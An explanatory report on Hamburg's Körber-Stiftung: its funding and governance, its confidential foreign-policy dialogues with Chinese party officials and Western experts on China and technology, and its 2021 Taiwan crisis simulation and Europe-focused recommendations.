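# The Körber-Stiftung's dialogues on China and on Europe's place in the US–China technology rivalry

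## What is the Körber-Stiftung, and how do its foreign-policy dialogues work?

The Körber-Stiftung, or Körber Foundation, is a private non-profit foundation in Hamburg, Germany. The entrepreneur Kurt A. Körber established it in 1959, and its work now includes science prizes, school projects, theatre, ageing and foreign policy. Its foreign-policy work consists of talks among politicians, officials and experts, many of them behind closed doors, as well as crisis simulations and surveys. The foundation first took its main discussion series to Beijing in 2000 and has held it in China several times since. More recently it has discussed where Europe should stand while the United States and China compete over computer chips, artificial intelligence and other technologies that both regard as vital to their security.

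### Ownership, money and staff

The Körber-Stiftung is the sole shareholder of Körber AG, the holding company of a technology group with three business areas (Pharma, Supply Chain and Technologies), and receives dividends from it. According to the foundation's *We are committed to transparency*, the group had sales of €3.1 billion in 2025 and more than 13,000 employees. No other legal entity contributes more than a tenth of the foundation's yearly income, so it does not depend on a ministry or an outside donor the way many policy institutes do.

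*Stiftungen in Hamburg 2024*, a data sheet from the Bundesverband Deutscher Stiftungen (the German association of foundations), lists the Körber-Stiftung's 2023 equity as €556 million and its total spending as €25.8 million, of which €22.3 million went to charitable purposes. The equity figure is a book value, the value recorded in the accounts, and is a poor guide to what Körber AG would sell for. The spending covers all of the foundation's work, and only part of it goes to the foreign-policy department.

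Three bodies govern the foundation. An executive board of two or three people manages it. Thomas Paulsen has chaired that board since January 2025, and Eva Nemela is its other member. An advisory board (*Stiftungsrat*) oversees the charitable work and must approve the yearly spending plan. A financial board (*Kuratorium*) oversees the assets and decides how the foundation votes its shares in Körber AG, but may not make decisions about the company's day-to-day business. The statute (Körber-Stiftung, 2023) also provides that the advisory and financial boards choose their own new members, and that the heads of Körber AG's supervisory and management boards should sit on the financial board. Hamburg's judicial authority supervises the foundation under state law.

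Sarah Pagung now runs the international affairs department and the Berlin office, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *International Politics*, though some of the foundation's other web pages still list her predecessor, Nora Müller, as the contact. Pagung has about ten colleagues, not counting student assistants. She previously led two of the formats described below, the Berlin Foreign Policy Forum and the Körber Policy Game, and before that worked at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. She specialises in Russian foreign, security and information policy and in German–Russian relations, according to the Beirat Zivile Krisenprävention's profile *Dr Sarah Pagung*. She joined the Beirat, a German advisory board on crisis prevention, in June 2026.

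### Terms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, while Track 2 talks are between people who hold no office, such as scholars or retired officials. Track 1.5 talks bring together serving officials and outside experts.

Most of the foundation's closed meetings fit the label "Track 1.5", but the foundation does not use that term or "Track 2" when presenting its department and formats. It prefers words such as "dialogue" and "exchange", and it likes to quote its founder's motto about talking to each other rather than about each other.

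*Our Political Breakfasts and Background Discussions 2025* (2025) describes both the breakfasts and the Körber-Stiftung's Round Table as taking place in a "confidential setting". It doesn't mention the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what was said but may not reveal who said it. The confidential setting may be stricter than the rule and might forbid guests from publishing an argument they heard there, even without identifying who made it.

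The topics of the talks have their own specialized terms. Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology, such as advanced chips, to certain countries or buyers. Decoupling means broadly cutting economic or technological ties with a country, while de-risking means reducing only the dependencies that a government judges dangerous. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the European Union, to make its own choices about the digital technology it relies on. It concerns Europe's relationship with the United States as much as with China, since American companies supply much of the software and cloud computing that Europeans use.

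### What confidentiality gains and costs

Meeting in private should make participants more candid. An official who speaks in public states a government's position, and journalists and other governments treat any departure from it as news. In a closed meeting, the same official can float a compromise, admit that a policy is failing, or ask a question that would sound naive in public. The foundation gives roughly the same reason, saying that privacy is meant to make the discussion open and constructive.

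Outside readers can usually learn a meeting's title, date and place, and sometimes the guest list or a summary. They cannot tell from these who argued what, whether anyone changed their mind, or whether a remark reached a minister. The host has normally written or commissioned any summary, and has some interest in making the meeting look worthwhile. A published guest list is therefore good evidence that the foundation brought certain people together, but very weak evidence that the meeting had any influence.

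### The formats

The oldest format is the Bergedorf Round Table, named after the Hamburg district where it began in 1961. It is the only programme that the foundation's statute mentions by name. The early meetings dealt mostly with industrial society at home. The Körber-Stiftung's *Archive*, a list of meetings up to 2023, includes one on cybernetics in 1963 and another on automation in 1965. The series soon covered East–West relations too, with a meeting in Leningrad in 1970, and from the 1990s it met in many different places. Today it gathers small groups, usually for one to three days, to discuss German and European foreign and security policy. Russia, where the Round Table met as late as 2017, listed the foundation as an "undesirable" organisation in 2025.

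Guests attend by invitation, and published lists give a fair idea of who comes. The Körber-Stiftung's *181st Bergedorf Round Table* (2023), on a meeting in Berlin about Germany's business model, lists a state secretary from the German foreign ministry, the policy planning director of Qatar's foreign ministry, the director of a Berlin think tank and a correspondent of the French newspaper *Le Monde*. The correspondent's presence shows that journalists can attend these confidential meetings, presumably on the same terms as everyone else. The Körber-Stiftung's *184th Bergedorf Round Table* (2024) lists members of the German parliament and an official from the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates. Paulsen hosted both meetings, and an outside expert moderated each.

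Both lists also identify some participants as former or current Munich Young Leaders, members of a programme for younger decision-makers that the foundation runs with the Munich Security Conference. The foundation therefore draws partly on a network it helped build. This makes it easier to find people willing to talk, but may narrow the range of people who take part.

The secrecy is only partial, since readers can request the protocols of individual meetings through an e-mail address on the archive page. The foundation does not say there how full the protocols are or whether they attribute remarks to named speakers.

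Political Breakfasts are smaller events, at which one head of state, minister or leader of an international organisation speaks to an invited group from Berlin's foreign-policy community and then joins a discussion. The Körber-Stiftung's *Political Breakfasts* lists past speakers such as Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general of NATO. The foundation also holds what it calls background discussions, some of them online. In both formats, the speakers' names and photographs are public but the conversation is private.

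In the Körber Policy Game, politicians, officials and experts form country teams and respond to a fictional future crisis, which the organisers base on current trends. The purpose, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Körber Policy Game*, is to understand the different players' interests and priorities and to find possible policy options. The 2021 game dealt with a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Later games covered Donald Trump's return to office, European support for Ukraine, a Russian victory there, and a new war in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The foundation has published results for several games, so there is a fuller written record of them than of its breakfasts. However, a team that plays China in Berlin can only make a well-informed guess about Chinese behaviour, and other players might have guessed differently.

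The Berlin Foreign Policy Forum is the public part of the programme. The foundation and the German foreign ministry started it in 2011 to mark 60 years since the ministry's post-war re-establishment. It has taken place every year since, and the ministry is still a co-host. According to the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum*, more than half of the participants come from abroad. The forum's stated aim is to interest a wider public in foreign policy. Because speakers know they are addressing that public, their remarks are easy to quote but less likely to depart from an official line.

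Two other formats include surveys. The Berlin Pulse is a yearly publication that combines essays by prominent international authors with a representative survey of what Germans think about foreign policy. The Körber Emerging Middle Powers Initiative surveys specialists instead of the public and brings them together with German counterparts. A middle power is a state with regional or global influence that is not a great power. According to the Körber-Stiftung's *Körber Emerging Middle Powers Initiative*, emerging middle powers such as Brazil, India and South Africa want to reform the international system without overturning it, and do not aspire to be great powers themselves.

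The Körber-Stiftung's *Emerging Middle Powers Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 foreign-policy experts in Brazil, Germany, India, Indonesia and South Africa. That is a large number for an expert survey, but the organisers choose whom to ask. The South African Institute of International Affairs' *New survey reveals South Africa, Brazil, India and Germany's attitudes* explains that, in an earlier round, the foundation or a partner institute in each country invited every participant individually, contacted people repeatedly to raise the response rate, and offered them the results as an incentive. Each link to the questionnaire worked only once. The answers show what people within reach of those institutes think, but they do not represent all experts in a country, still less its population.

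### Independence

The Körber-Stiftung lives on dividends from one company, Körber AG, and critics have questioned whose interests it serves because of the company's tobacco business. The *Tobacco Supply Chain Database* (2023), from the University of Bath's Tobacco Control Research Group, classes Körber AG as an independent supplier to the tobacco industry, focused particularly on machines for processing tobacco leaf and making cigarettes. Some German media have described the foundation's links with politics as too close. One example is its history competition for young people, which has had the German president as patron. In the critics' view, such links violate guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention on relations between governments and the tobacco industry.

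In a reply published in 2015, the foundation denied any connection between its activities and Körber AG's fields of business, and said it was not trying to deny the harm that tobacco does. The denial may well be right about the content of its programmes, but the critics' complaint is about reputation and access. They argue that a company's owner gains standing from a president's patronage whatever the pupils write about. One could make the same argument about a conference that the foreign ministry co-hosts.

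The company's business in China matters more for dialogues about that country. Körber AG's pharmaceutical arm sells to Chinese drug makers. Körber (2024) announced in September that Taibang, one of China's largest makers of blood products, would use its production software at two plants, in Tai'an and Guiyang. The Chinese edition of the release quotes the head of Körber's pharma business in China, who calls the partnership "an important milestone in our China business" (Körber, 2024). Two other Chinese companies, Yaopharma and Walvax, have bought Körber's machines. The group's annual report *Jahresbericht 2012* records 135 employees at a new Shanghai site in its tissue-machinery business, which is no longer among the group's listed areas.

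A broad decoupling would put the group's sales of medicine packaging and factory software in China at risk, and with them some of the foundation's income, even though these products have little to do with the advanced chips at the centre of the US–China dispute. It is hard to judge how much income is at risk, because the foundation reports only the group's total sales, with no figure for China.

The statute keeps the shareholding and the charitable work under separate boards, but several people sit on more than one of them. Richard Bauer chairs both Körber AG's supervisory board and the foundation's financial board, and the Körber-Stiftung's *Executive bodies* also lists him on the advisory board. Körber's *Thomas Böck, Dirk Hoke, and Dr. Thomas Paulsen join the Supervisory Board* reports that Paulsen joined the company's supervisory board in April 2025. He took the seat of Lothar Dittmer,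 his predecessor as head of the foundation, who now chairs its advisory board. Paulsen therefore has a duty both to the foundation and to a company with customers in China, though this is not evidence that Körber AG's sales have influenced the foundation's choice of guests or topics.

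## Whom has the foundation brought together on China and technology, and what did they discuss?

Published guest lists and agendas give a partial record of these meetings. Since 2018 the foundation has hosted senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party, Chinese scholars and American security specialists, often at separate events. Of the documented Round Tables with Chinese guests, only the one in March 2021 was mainly about technology. At the others, technology was one item on a longer agenda about trade and world order, and the published summaries don't discuss particular chips or export rules.

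### Beijing, 2018

The Round Table had met in China four times before its December 2018 meeting in Beijing. The first meeting, in 2000, had the title "China: Partner in der Weltwirtschaft" (China: partner in the world economy). Later meetings, in 2010, 2012 and 2015, were about global governance, China's aims and the rules of the international order.

The 169th Round Table, on 9–10 December 2018, covered EU–China relations in a changing global order. The foundation organised it with the research office of the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The department handles relations with foreign parties and organisations and is separate from China's foreign ministry. The German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, addressed the participants during an official visit to China, according to the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC, 2018), whose director,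 Andrey Kortunov, also took part. RIAC describes the other guests as politicians, diplomats and experts from the EU and China, and mentions no Americans.

Steinmeier's speech gave the event more standing than a foundation could have given it alone. It also makes the event hard to classify, because a head of state spoke, but the two hosts, a private body and a party office, could not commit a government to anything.

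### The 2021 meeting on digital technology

The 175th Round Table met online on 26–27 March 2021. The agenda in the Körber-Stiftung's *The Geopolitics of Digital Transformation* (2021) listed AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks as fields in which states were competing for the lead. It called technological leadership "a – if not the – decisive factor" in the competition between great powers. Participants were to discuss how the EU could strengthen its digital sovereignty, how the technology race affected the balance of power, and who should regulate cyberspace and new technologies. The published text does not mention chips or export controls, although Washington had restricted sales to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2019.

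The Körber-Stiftung published the names of 36 participants, five of whom belonged to the foundation itself. The other 31 divide as follows.

| Group | Guests |
|---|---|
| National, EU and NATO officials, including Estonia's president | 9 |
| Officials of the Chinese Communist Party | 2 |
| Members of the German parliament | 3 |
| Think tanks, universities and non-profit bodies | 12 |
| Journalists | 3 |
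| Companies (Microsoft and the Chertoff Group) | 2 |

The meeting fits the label Track 1.5 because only some of the guests, 14 of 31, held public or party office. Some of the officials dealt with digital policy every day. Cédric O was France's secretary of state for the digital transition, Anthony Whelan advised the president of the European Commission on digital matters, and Michael Vetter ran information technology at the German defence ministry.

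Three guests came from China. Guo Yezhou was a vice-minister of the International Department, and Jin Xin headed its research office, which was the foundation's partner in 2018. Wang Huiyao is the founder and president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. None of the three came from a technology ministry or company, so European officials could not ask anyone from either how Beijing meant to regulate AI.

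Five guests worked at American institutions. They included Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security who chairs the consultancy named after him, and James Lewis, who directed the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. No serving US official is on the list, so the Americans could explain Washington's thinking but not speak for the government, whereas two people on China's side represented the ruling party. US officials may have been absent because President Biden had been in office for only two months, though nothing published confirms this.

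Business was also thinly represented. Microsoft sent a senior director for European government affairs, but no Chinese or Western maker of chips or 5G equipment took part. These companies have the most to lose from a split in their markets, and this was the only meeting that dealt mainly with the subject.

### Wider guest lists, fewer party officials

The 177th Round Table, also held online, covered Europe and the Indo-Pacific on 22 November 2021. The Körber-Stiftung's *Shaping the Future Together?* (2021) lists guests including Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, and specialists from Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia. Wang Huiyao was the only listed guest from an institution in mainland China. The Americans included Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at a Washington centre for cyber and technology policy, and Ali Wyne, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group.

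Participants in the 181st Round Table, held in Berlin on 17–18 March 2023, discussed whether Germany's business model could survive "deglobalization". According to the Körber-Stiftung's *Reinventing the German (Business) Model?* (2023), the guests included Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University; Peter Rough of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington; and Mikko Huotari, director of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. Beijing had sanctioned Huotari's institute in 2021, so the meeting gave him and a Chinese scholar a chance to talk.

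Google and Mercedes-Benz each sent a manager responsible for government or international affairs. Stephan Seifert, then chief executive of Körber AG, also joined the debate on how Germany should trade in a more hostile world.

A year later, guests at the 184th Round Table discussed global cooperation in a "non-Western world". They came from many African, Asian and Latin American countries. The Körber-Stiftung's *Rethinking Global Cooperation in a Non-Western World* (2024) lists one guest from a Chinese university, Dingding Chen of Jinan University in Guangzhou.

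### Liu Jianchao in Berlin

Officials from the International Department also took part in the foundation's smaller events. Qian Hongshan, another of the department's vice-ministers, spoke online to German members of parliament, officials and researchers in December 2022, shortly after the Communist Party's 20th congress. Liu Jianchao, the department's minister, came to a Political Breakfast on 12 October 2023. The Körber-Stiftung's *Our Political Breakfasts and Background Discussions 2023* (2023) gives his subject only as "current foreign and security policy issues". Photographs show that the guests included China's ambassador, Wu Ken, and the prominent German parliamentarians Norbert Röttgen and Jürgen Trittin.

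Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was a guest in February 2023 and again a year later. Her 2023 breakfast covered Russia's war in Ukraine and China's relations with EU countries and the United States. The Körber-Stiftung's *Political Breakfast with Fu Ying, 20 February 2024* (2024) gives the topic of the second conversation only as Chinese domestic and foreign policy. The only American speaker at these breakfasts and briefings in 2022 and 2023 was David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, who discussed Russia's invasion of Ukraine four days after it began.

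Liu returned for the 186th Round Table, in Berlin on 24 September 2024, where about 50 people discussed Germany, the EU and China. The foundation's photographs show him with Wolfgang Schmidt, who then ran Chancellor Olaf Scholz's office. Other Chinese guests in the photographs are Wang Huiyao, the Europe specialist Cui Hongjian and the Shanghai investor Li Shimo.

The agenda in the Körber-Stiftung's *Mapping Futures, Managing Expectations* (2024) listed technology among the subjects on which Europe and China increasingly diverge. Yet its only question about technology was whether they could "join forces" in setting technical standards, a common task it listed alongside climate change. Other questions concerned trade disputes, current wars and rebuilding trust. The treatment of technology was gentler than in 2021, when the foundation wrote of a "race for technological dominance". The foundation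 may have wanted an agenda that a Chinese minister could accept, or the treatment may differ only because the meeting covered the whole relationship between Europe and China.

The foundation also has contacts at staff level. Two weeks before Liu's visit, a Körber project manager went to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing to present results from the Berlin Pulse survey. CISS (2024) reports that the two sides used the results to discuss how Chinese and Germans see each other.

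### 2025 and 2026

No documented event in the next two years included a Chinese party official. The 188th Round Table, in June 2025, was about India. The organisers saw US–China competition as a pressure that Berlin, Brussels and New Delhi all had to cope with, and as one reason for them to cooperate on digital innovation and other new technologies, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Shaping the Future Together* (2025).

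The Chinese speaker at the Berlin Foreign Policy Forum that November, Peking University professor Wang Dong, joined a UN under-secretary-general and a manager from Germany's development agency on a panel about global cooperation. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute spoke nearly five hours later, on a panel about Europe and America. The Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2025* (2025) lists no session in which Chinese and American speakers debated each other.

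*Professor Wang Dong Attends the 2025 Berlin Foreign Policy Forum* (2026), published by Wang's own institute, iGCU, reports that he criticised the conditions traditional donors attach to aid and called for an end to "friend or foe" thinking. He also attended a closed lunch on Ukraine, where he "articulated China's position". The foundation publishes less than this about its closed meetings. The Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2026* (2026) announces that the next forum will be held on 24 November, with the broad theme of German foreign policy in an age of growing multipolarity.

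The foundation has held single meetings with mixed guests rather than a standing channel between the United States, China and Europe, which would have regular dates, a stable membership and some agreement among the three sides to keep meeting. The 175th meeting came closest to a three-way conversation about technology. The foundation held its transatlantic Round Table of October 2020 separately from its meetings on Europe and China. The nearest thing to a lasting tie is with the International Department, whose officials appeared at foundation events in 2018, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but that tie does not include the United States.

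### A party body as partner

In China the party stands above the state, so a party department can be closer to decisions than a ministry. The International Department is smaller than the foreign ministry and deals mainly with foreign political parties. However, it reports to the office of the commission through which Xi Jinping directs foreign policy (Cunningham, 2025, *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges*). Its work came to overlap with the ministry's, particularly under Liu, who travelled so much that one American think tank called him a "shadow foreign minister". This made him a nearly ideal guest for a foundation that wants its guests' arguments to reach senior people in Beijing.

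Party contacts can also continue while government contacts falter. In autumn 2025 the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, postponed a trip to China because he could not arrange enough meetings there. Lars Klingbeil, the vice-chancellor and co-leader of the Social Democrats, still planned to chair his party's talks with the Communist Party in Beijing the following month, as Bermingham reported in *German vice-chancellor to lead Social Democrat-Beijing talks as ties fray*. Similarly, two officials of the International Department joined the foundation's online meeting with European officials in 2021, in the same week that the EU and China imposed sanctions on each other.

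Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, sees these contacts very differently. In a July 2023 security notice to politicians and officials, *Das IDCPC als Teil von Chinas Nachrichtendienstapparat*, it concluded that the department (IDCPC) in practice also acts like an intelligence service. According to the notice, the department's staff look for German politicians sympathetic to Beijing, encourage them to speak up for Chinese interests, and draw out information in ordinary conversation for regular reports. Most work openly in Chinese embassies, though some occasionally work under cover.

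The notice advised Germans to use "special caution and restraint" but did not tell them to refuse contact. It also warned them to avoid anything that could count as working for a foreign intelligence service under the criminal code. Eleven weeks later, the foundation hosted Liu at a breakfast, where his audience included representatives of federal ministries. Table.Media's *Espionage* (2024) reported that China's embassy had publicly and harshly criticised the service's warnings about Chinese espionage.

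The reporting that worries the intelligence service is also the most likely way for a European argument to reach the party leadership. If Liu's staff wrote up what a German parliamentarian said about export controls, their report gave Beijing both the argument and information about German politics, so each side could reasonably call the meeting useful. But a serving party official has little freedom to depart from the party's position, even in private, while a German member of parliament can speculate, complain about the chancellor or admit to doubts. Confidentiality therefore probably does more to help the German participants speak openly than the Chinese ones.

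Independent scholars might speak more freely, but their views matter only if they can reach people in power. *Chinese Experts’ Foreign Policy Influence* (Schlesselmann, 2026) summarises research by Sabine Mokry, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. She finds that Chinese scholars and think-tank analysts can influence foreign policy despite the concentration of power under Xi. Their influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and on whether the state has signalled that it wants expertise.

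Given that finding, a host in Berlin can choose guests who are close to the party but cannot make anyone in Beijing want their advice. Inviting both party officials and scholars, as in 2021 and 2024, is therefore sensible. Officials alone would bring access and prepared statements, while outsiders alone might speak candidly without anyone in Beijing reading what they said.

Organising a conference with an official's department also goes further than inviting him, since a co-organiser normally has some say over topics and guests. The foundation has not published how it and the research office divided those choices in 2018. The Bavarian Hanns Seidel Foundation also works with a party body. In June 2025 its *Building bridges in times of global challenges* (2025) described a dialogue programme with the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials.

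### The loss of Liu Jianchao

Chinese authorities took Liu away for questioning in early August 2025 and searched his house, according to sources cited in *Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the matter, but the authorities did not comment. Liu was not among the members the party's Central Committee expelled that October. The department did officially confirm his replacement, updating its website at the end of September to name Liu Haixing as its head, according to Caixin's *China Names Security Veteran Liu Haixing to Lead Party’s International Department* (2025).

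The new minister spent much of his career in diplomatic posts in Europe, including three years as a minister at the Chinese embassy in Paris, according to the Associated Press (2025). He came to the department from the office of the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. Cunningham notes that the minister has never been an ambassador or a vice foreign minister, but that observers widely believe Xi trusts him.

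Liu Jianchao also took part in a dialogue between the Chinese Communist Party and the SPD that Willy Brandt and Deng Xiaoping had begun in 1984. He met Klingbeil in Berlin on 23 September 2024, the day before the 186th Round Table, and the two parties signed a memorandum on the dialogue's structure and main subjects, according to the SPD (2024). Liu Haixing later took over the Chinese side and met Klingbeil in Beijing in November 2025, according to the Macau Post Daily's *CPC, Germany’s SPD hold 2nd strategic dialogue in Beijing* (2025).

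The Körber-Stiftung has no comparable written arrangement on public record and no documented meeting with the new minister. Its access may have depended more on Liu Jianchao personally, though the department had sent it senior guests before he took over. At the least, the foundation spent two years building trust with Liu and now has to start again with his successor. Liu's former colleagues may also be warier of foreign invitations for a while because he is under investigation.

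### What the meetings achieved, and how other dialogues compare

No public evidence links a policy change in any capital to one of these meetings. The guest lists do show that the foundation has brought in future decision-makers. Wadephul attended the 177th Round Table as a member of parliament and later became foreign minister. Friedrich Merz attended the 181st as leader of the opposition and is now chancellor.

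The Round Table had its own periodical from 1962 to 1994, according to *Außenpolitik im Dialogformat*, from the Arbeitsstelle für Geschichte der Publizistik, a research unit at the University of Cologne. Historians can use that printed series to study the Cold War meetings, but anyone studying the China meetings has only guest lists unless they ask the foundation for protocols.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, held a Track 2 discussion between European and Chinese experts with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy on 24 March 2025. Its summary, *Opportunity for a Europe–China Reset?* (2025), published three months later, names no participants but sets out what each side argued, which is almost the opposite of what the foundation chose to do.

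European participants suggested that China might be content with the current level of engagement, because Europe still supplied technology that China could no longer get from the United States. Chinese participants replied that this level might not be enough, and that they hoped to shape the world economy as equals of Europe and the United States. On Ukraine, the Chinese participants said Beijing lacked the leverage to get the warring sides to negotiate and could help more with reconstruction. The Europeans wanted to set conditions for China's role in reconstruction, including on digital systems, and doubted that Chinese peacekeepers would look neutral.

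Outsiders can use this summary. The remark about technology, for instance, identifies a bargaining chip that Europe may hold, and other experts can test whether it is real. The summary is the organisers' version, its recommendations to Washington fit the institute's general outlook, and it doesn't prove that the conversation had any influence. But readers can use it to judge the quality of the conversation, which they can't do from Körber's guest lists.

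Another approach is to have participants write under their own names. *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (di Carlo, 2025), an EU-funded collection, puts Chinese and European papers on the same subject side by side. Signed papers are easy to check and criticise, but a Chinese author who must publish is unlikely to stray far from the official line. The Körber-Stiftung could adopt the Quincy model, with unattributed summaries, which would let participants speak more candidly.

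Regular dialogue is difficult even with political backing. According to Table.Media's *Civil society* (2026), the German-Chinese Dialogue Forum met again in 2026 after a gap of more than six years, and public debate in the two countries was still diverging on controversial issues.

Governments can do things that none of these groups can. After a US–China summit in September 2026, Washington announced an official AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials on such a Track 1 channel can warn each other about a dangerous system and then order their agencies to act. Chertoff and Guo could have discussed the same danger in 2021, but neither could have committed his government to anything. The new dialogue is bilateral, so Europeans who want to influence it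 have to go through Washington or Beijing.

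## What did the foundation's Taiwan simulation and other publications conclude about Europe's choices?

In May 2021, two months after its Round Table on digital technology, the Körber-Stiftung ran a simulation of a crisis over Taiwan. It published the players' points of agreement and disagreement, along with recommendations for Europe. The foundation appears to have published no separate paper on export controls or AI. Most of what it has printed on those subjects is by outside authors in The Berlin Pulse, who give their own views.

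### The 2021 Policy Game

The foundation held the game online with the Asia-Pacific Programme of Chatham House, a London think tank. According to the Körber-Stiftung's *Escalation in the Taiwan Strait*, the players were senior experts, politicians and officials from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, with one team for each country. In the scenario, China was threatening to intervene in Taiwan while trade tensions between Beijing and Washington were high. The Chatham House Rule applied, so the published account gives the teams' positions but not the players' names.

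The teams feared for the world economy and their own, especially for industries such as semiconductors. China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make more than 75 per cent of the world's chips, according to *Preventing war in East Asia* (2024), from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign policy research agency. The teams wanted to diversify supply chains and find out how secure Europe's access to critical goods was. They thought Britain and the EU could work on this together.

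If the crisis turned violent, the teams preferred internationally coordinated sanctions to military action. They argued that Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause, would not apply, and they could not decide whether protecting Taiwan's democracy would justify fighting. They also expected a blockade of Taiwan to lead to fighting if it lasted more than a few days. These positions are hard to reconcile because sanctions usually take months to hurt an economy, so a war could begin before they had any effect. Sanctions would therefore have to work mainly as a threat that Beijing believed beforehand.

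The teams disagreed most about how closely to follow the United States.

| Team | Position on Washington | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Limit the damage first, and show only as much solidarity as necessary | A world divided into Chinese and American blocs; a public unwilling to get involved so far away |
| France | No unconditional support; a common EU position that might influence Washington | Chinese efforts to divide EU members |
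| Italy | No unconditional support; a common EU position | Whether Middle Eastern countries would side with China |
| United Kingdom | Stress the special relationship, but avoid being drawn into an escalation | Weighing stability in the strait against British economic interests |

The German team also proposed a European Solidarity Fund to soften the effect of Chinese sanctions on EU economies. Germany accounted for about a third of the EU's trade with China at the time, so its own companies might have been among the largest claimants. The organisers recorded no reaction from the other teams. In their recommendations, the organisers call for economic solidarity but do not mention the fund.

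### The six recommendations

The organisers advised European governments to do six things:

1. Prepare for the consequences of a crisis by surveying economic dependencies, pressure points and possible leverage, and by working out what sanctions and countersanctions would do to Europe. Critical goods and technologies, such as rare earths, deserved special attention.
2. Decide which interests in Taiwan matter most, and which political, economic and military instruments to use in which circumstances.
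3. Tell the United States in advance how much support to expect, especially military support, and plan with it for different scenarios.
4. Strengthen economic, political and security ties with partners in the Indo-Pacific.
5. Explain to the public why a crisis over Taiwan would matter, partly to counter disinformation and to justify the cost of sanctions.
6. Agree on whether Russia would probably side with China, stay ambivalent or mediate, and what might influence its choice.

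The survey of dependencies is the most practical of these, since a government can start one without deciding how far it would go for Taiwan. The sanctions the teams preferred also require one, because a threat of sanctions is hard to believe if the governments making it don't know how much Chinese retaliation would hurt them.

### What such a game can and cannot show

The players came from the countries they represented, and some held office, so they were well placed to judge what their governments would find difficult. This makes the German team's doubts about public support useful evidence. A game can also reveal missing preparations, such as the survey, before a real crisis does.

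The simulation is much weaker evidence about Beijing and Washington. The Körber-Stiftung's *Eskalation in der Straße von Taiwan* lists four European teams but no Chinese or American team. The players therefore could not learn whether a threat of sanctions would deter China, or how an American president would respond to Germany's limited solidarity.

The game also had few players and a single scenario. The foundation and Chatham House state that the analysis is theirs and not necessarily the participants'. The positions in the table are therefore the organisers' record of what they heard, and the recommendations are the organisers' own conclusions.

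Later exercises started from different scenarios and reached different conclusions. In April 2025, players in Brussels faced covert Chinese operations against both Taiwan and European countries, and the possibility of conflict in Europe and Asia at once. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the organisers, who worked with Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, found that the EU acted slowly, relied too much on rhetoric and took too few early military and economic steps. Szatkowski and Manea (2025) drew on another exercise and concluded that Europe's main contribution to a war over Taiwan would be to help supply a US-led coalition, whereas the 2021 players had hoped to keep their distance from such a war. Neither the 2021 teams nor Szatkowski and Manea thought that combat forces would be Europe's main contribution.

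### The advice after 2021

The organisers' example of rare earths was borne out in April 2025, when China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and some European makers of car parts had to stop production lines. The danger was already known in 2021. Koki Shigenoi, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, recalled in the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2023/2024* (2023) that China had cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010. Japan responded in part by identifying critical goods in its supply chains, which is close to what the foundation recommended to Europeans.

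Shigenoi also explained why a survey isn't enough. Companies can hold larger stocks or buy from several suppliers, but for some materials, including heavy rare earths and graphite, China may be the only realistic source. A government can then only accept the risk or try to deter Beijing from exploiting it. Shigenoi suggested that the G7 countries consider an economic version of NATO's Article 5, under which they would respond together to pressure on any one of them. The aim was to deter such pressure, whereas the German team's fund would have compensated victims afterward.

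The US chip controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, exposed a gap in the 2021 advice. By the time President Biden left office, the restrictions covered AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, advanced memory chips, design software and much else, according to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025). They also covered European technology. This mattered most for the Dutch company ASML, whose machines help make roughly 90 per cent of the world's semiconductors.

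SWP (2023), a Berlin research institute that advises the German parliament and government, contrasted these controls with those on Russia, which the United States and 37 other countries had imposed together. On China, Washington often acted alone, and Schüller reported in *Disengagement from China* that many European companies complained about this. SWP concluded that EU members needed a common position on the scope of their export controls, including how far to align them with the American ones.

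The 2021 recommendations include warning Washington about the limits of European support in a war, but they don't cover how Europeans should respond if Washington restricts what European companies may sell in peacetime. The teams discussed whether the US–China contest for technological supremacy was in Europe's interest, but the organisers published no answer. They could have foreseen such restrictions, because the Dutch government had been withholding a licence for ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, after American pressure.

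At first, China treated Europeans more gently than Americans. According to *The power of control*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, China took the United States to the World Trade Organization over the 2022 controls, targeted American companies and tried to separate Washington from its allies. Its response to the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines was largely cautious. The French team had worried about Chinese attempts to divide Europeans from one another, but here Beijing was trying to divide them from the United States.

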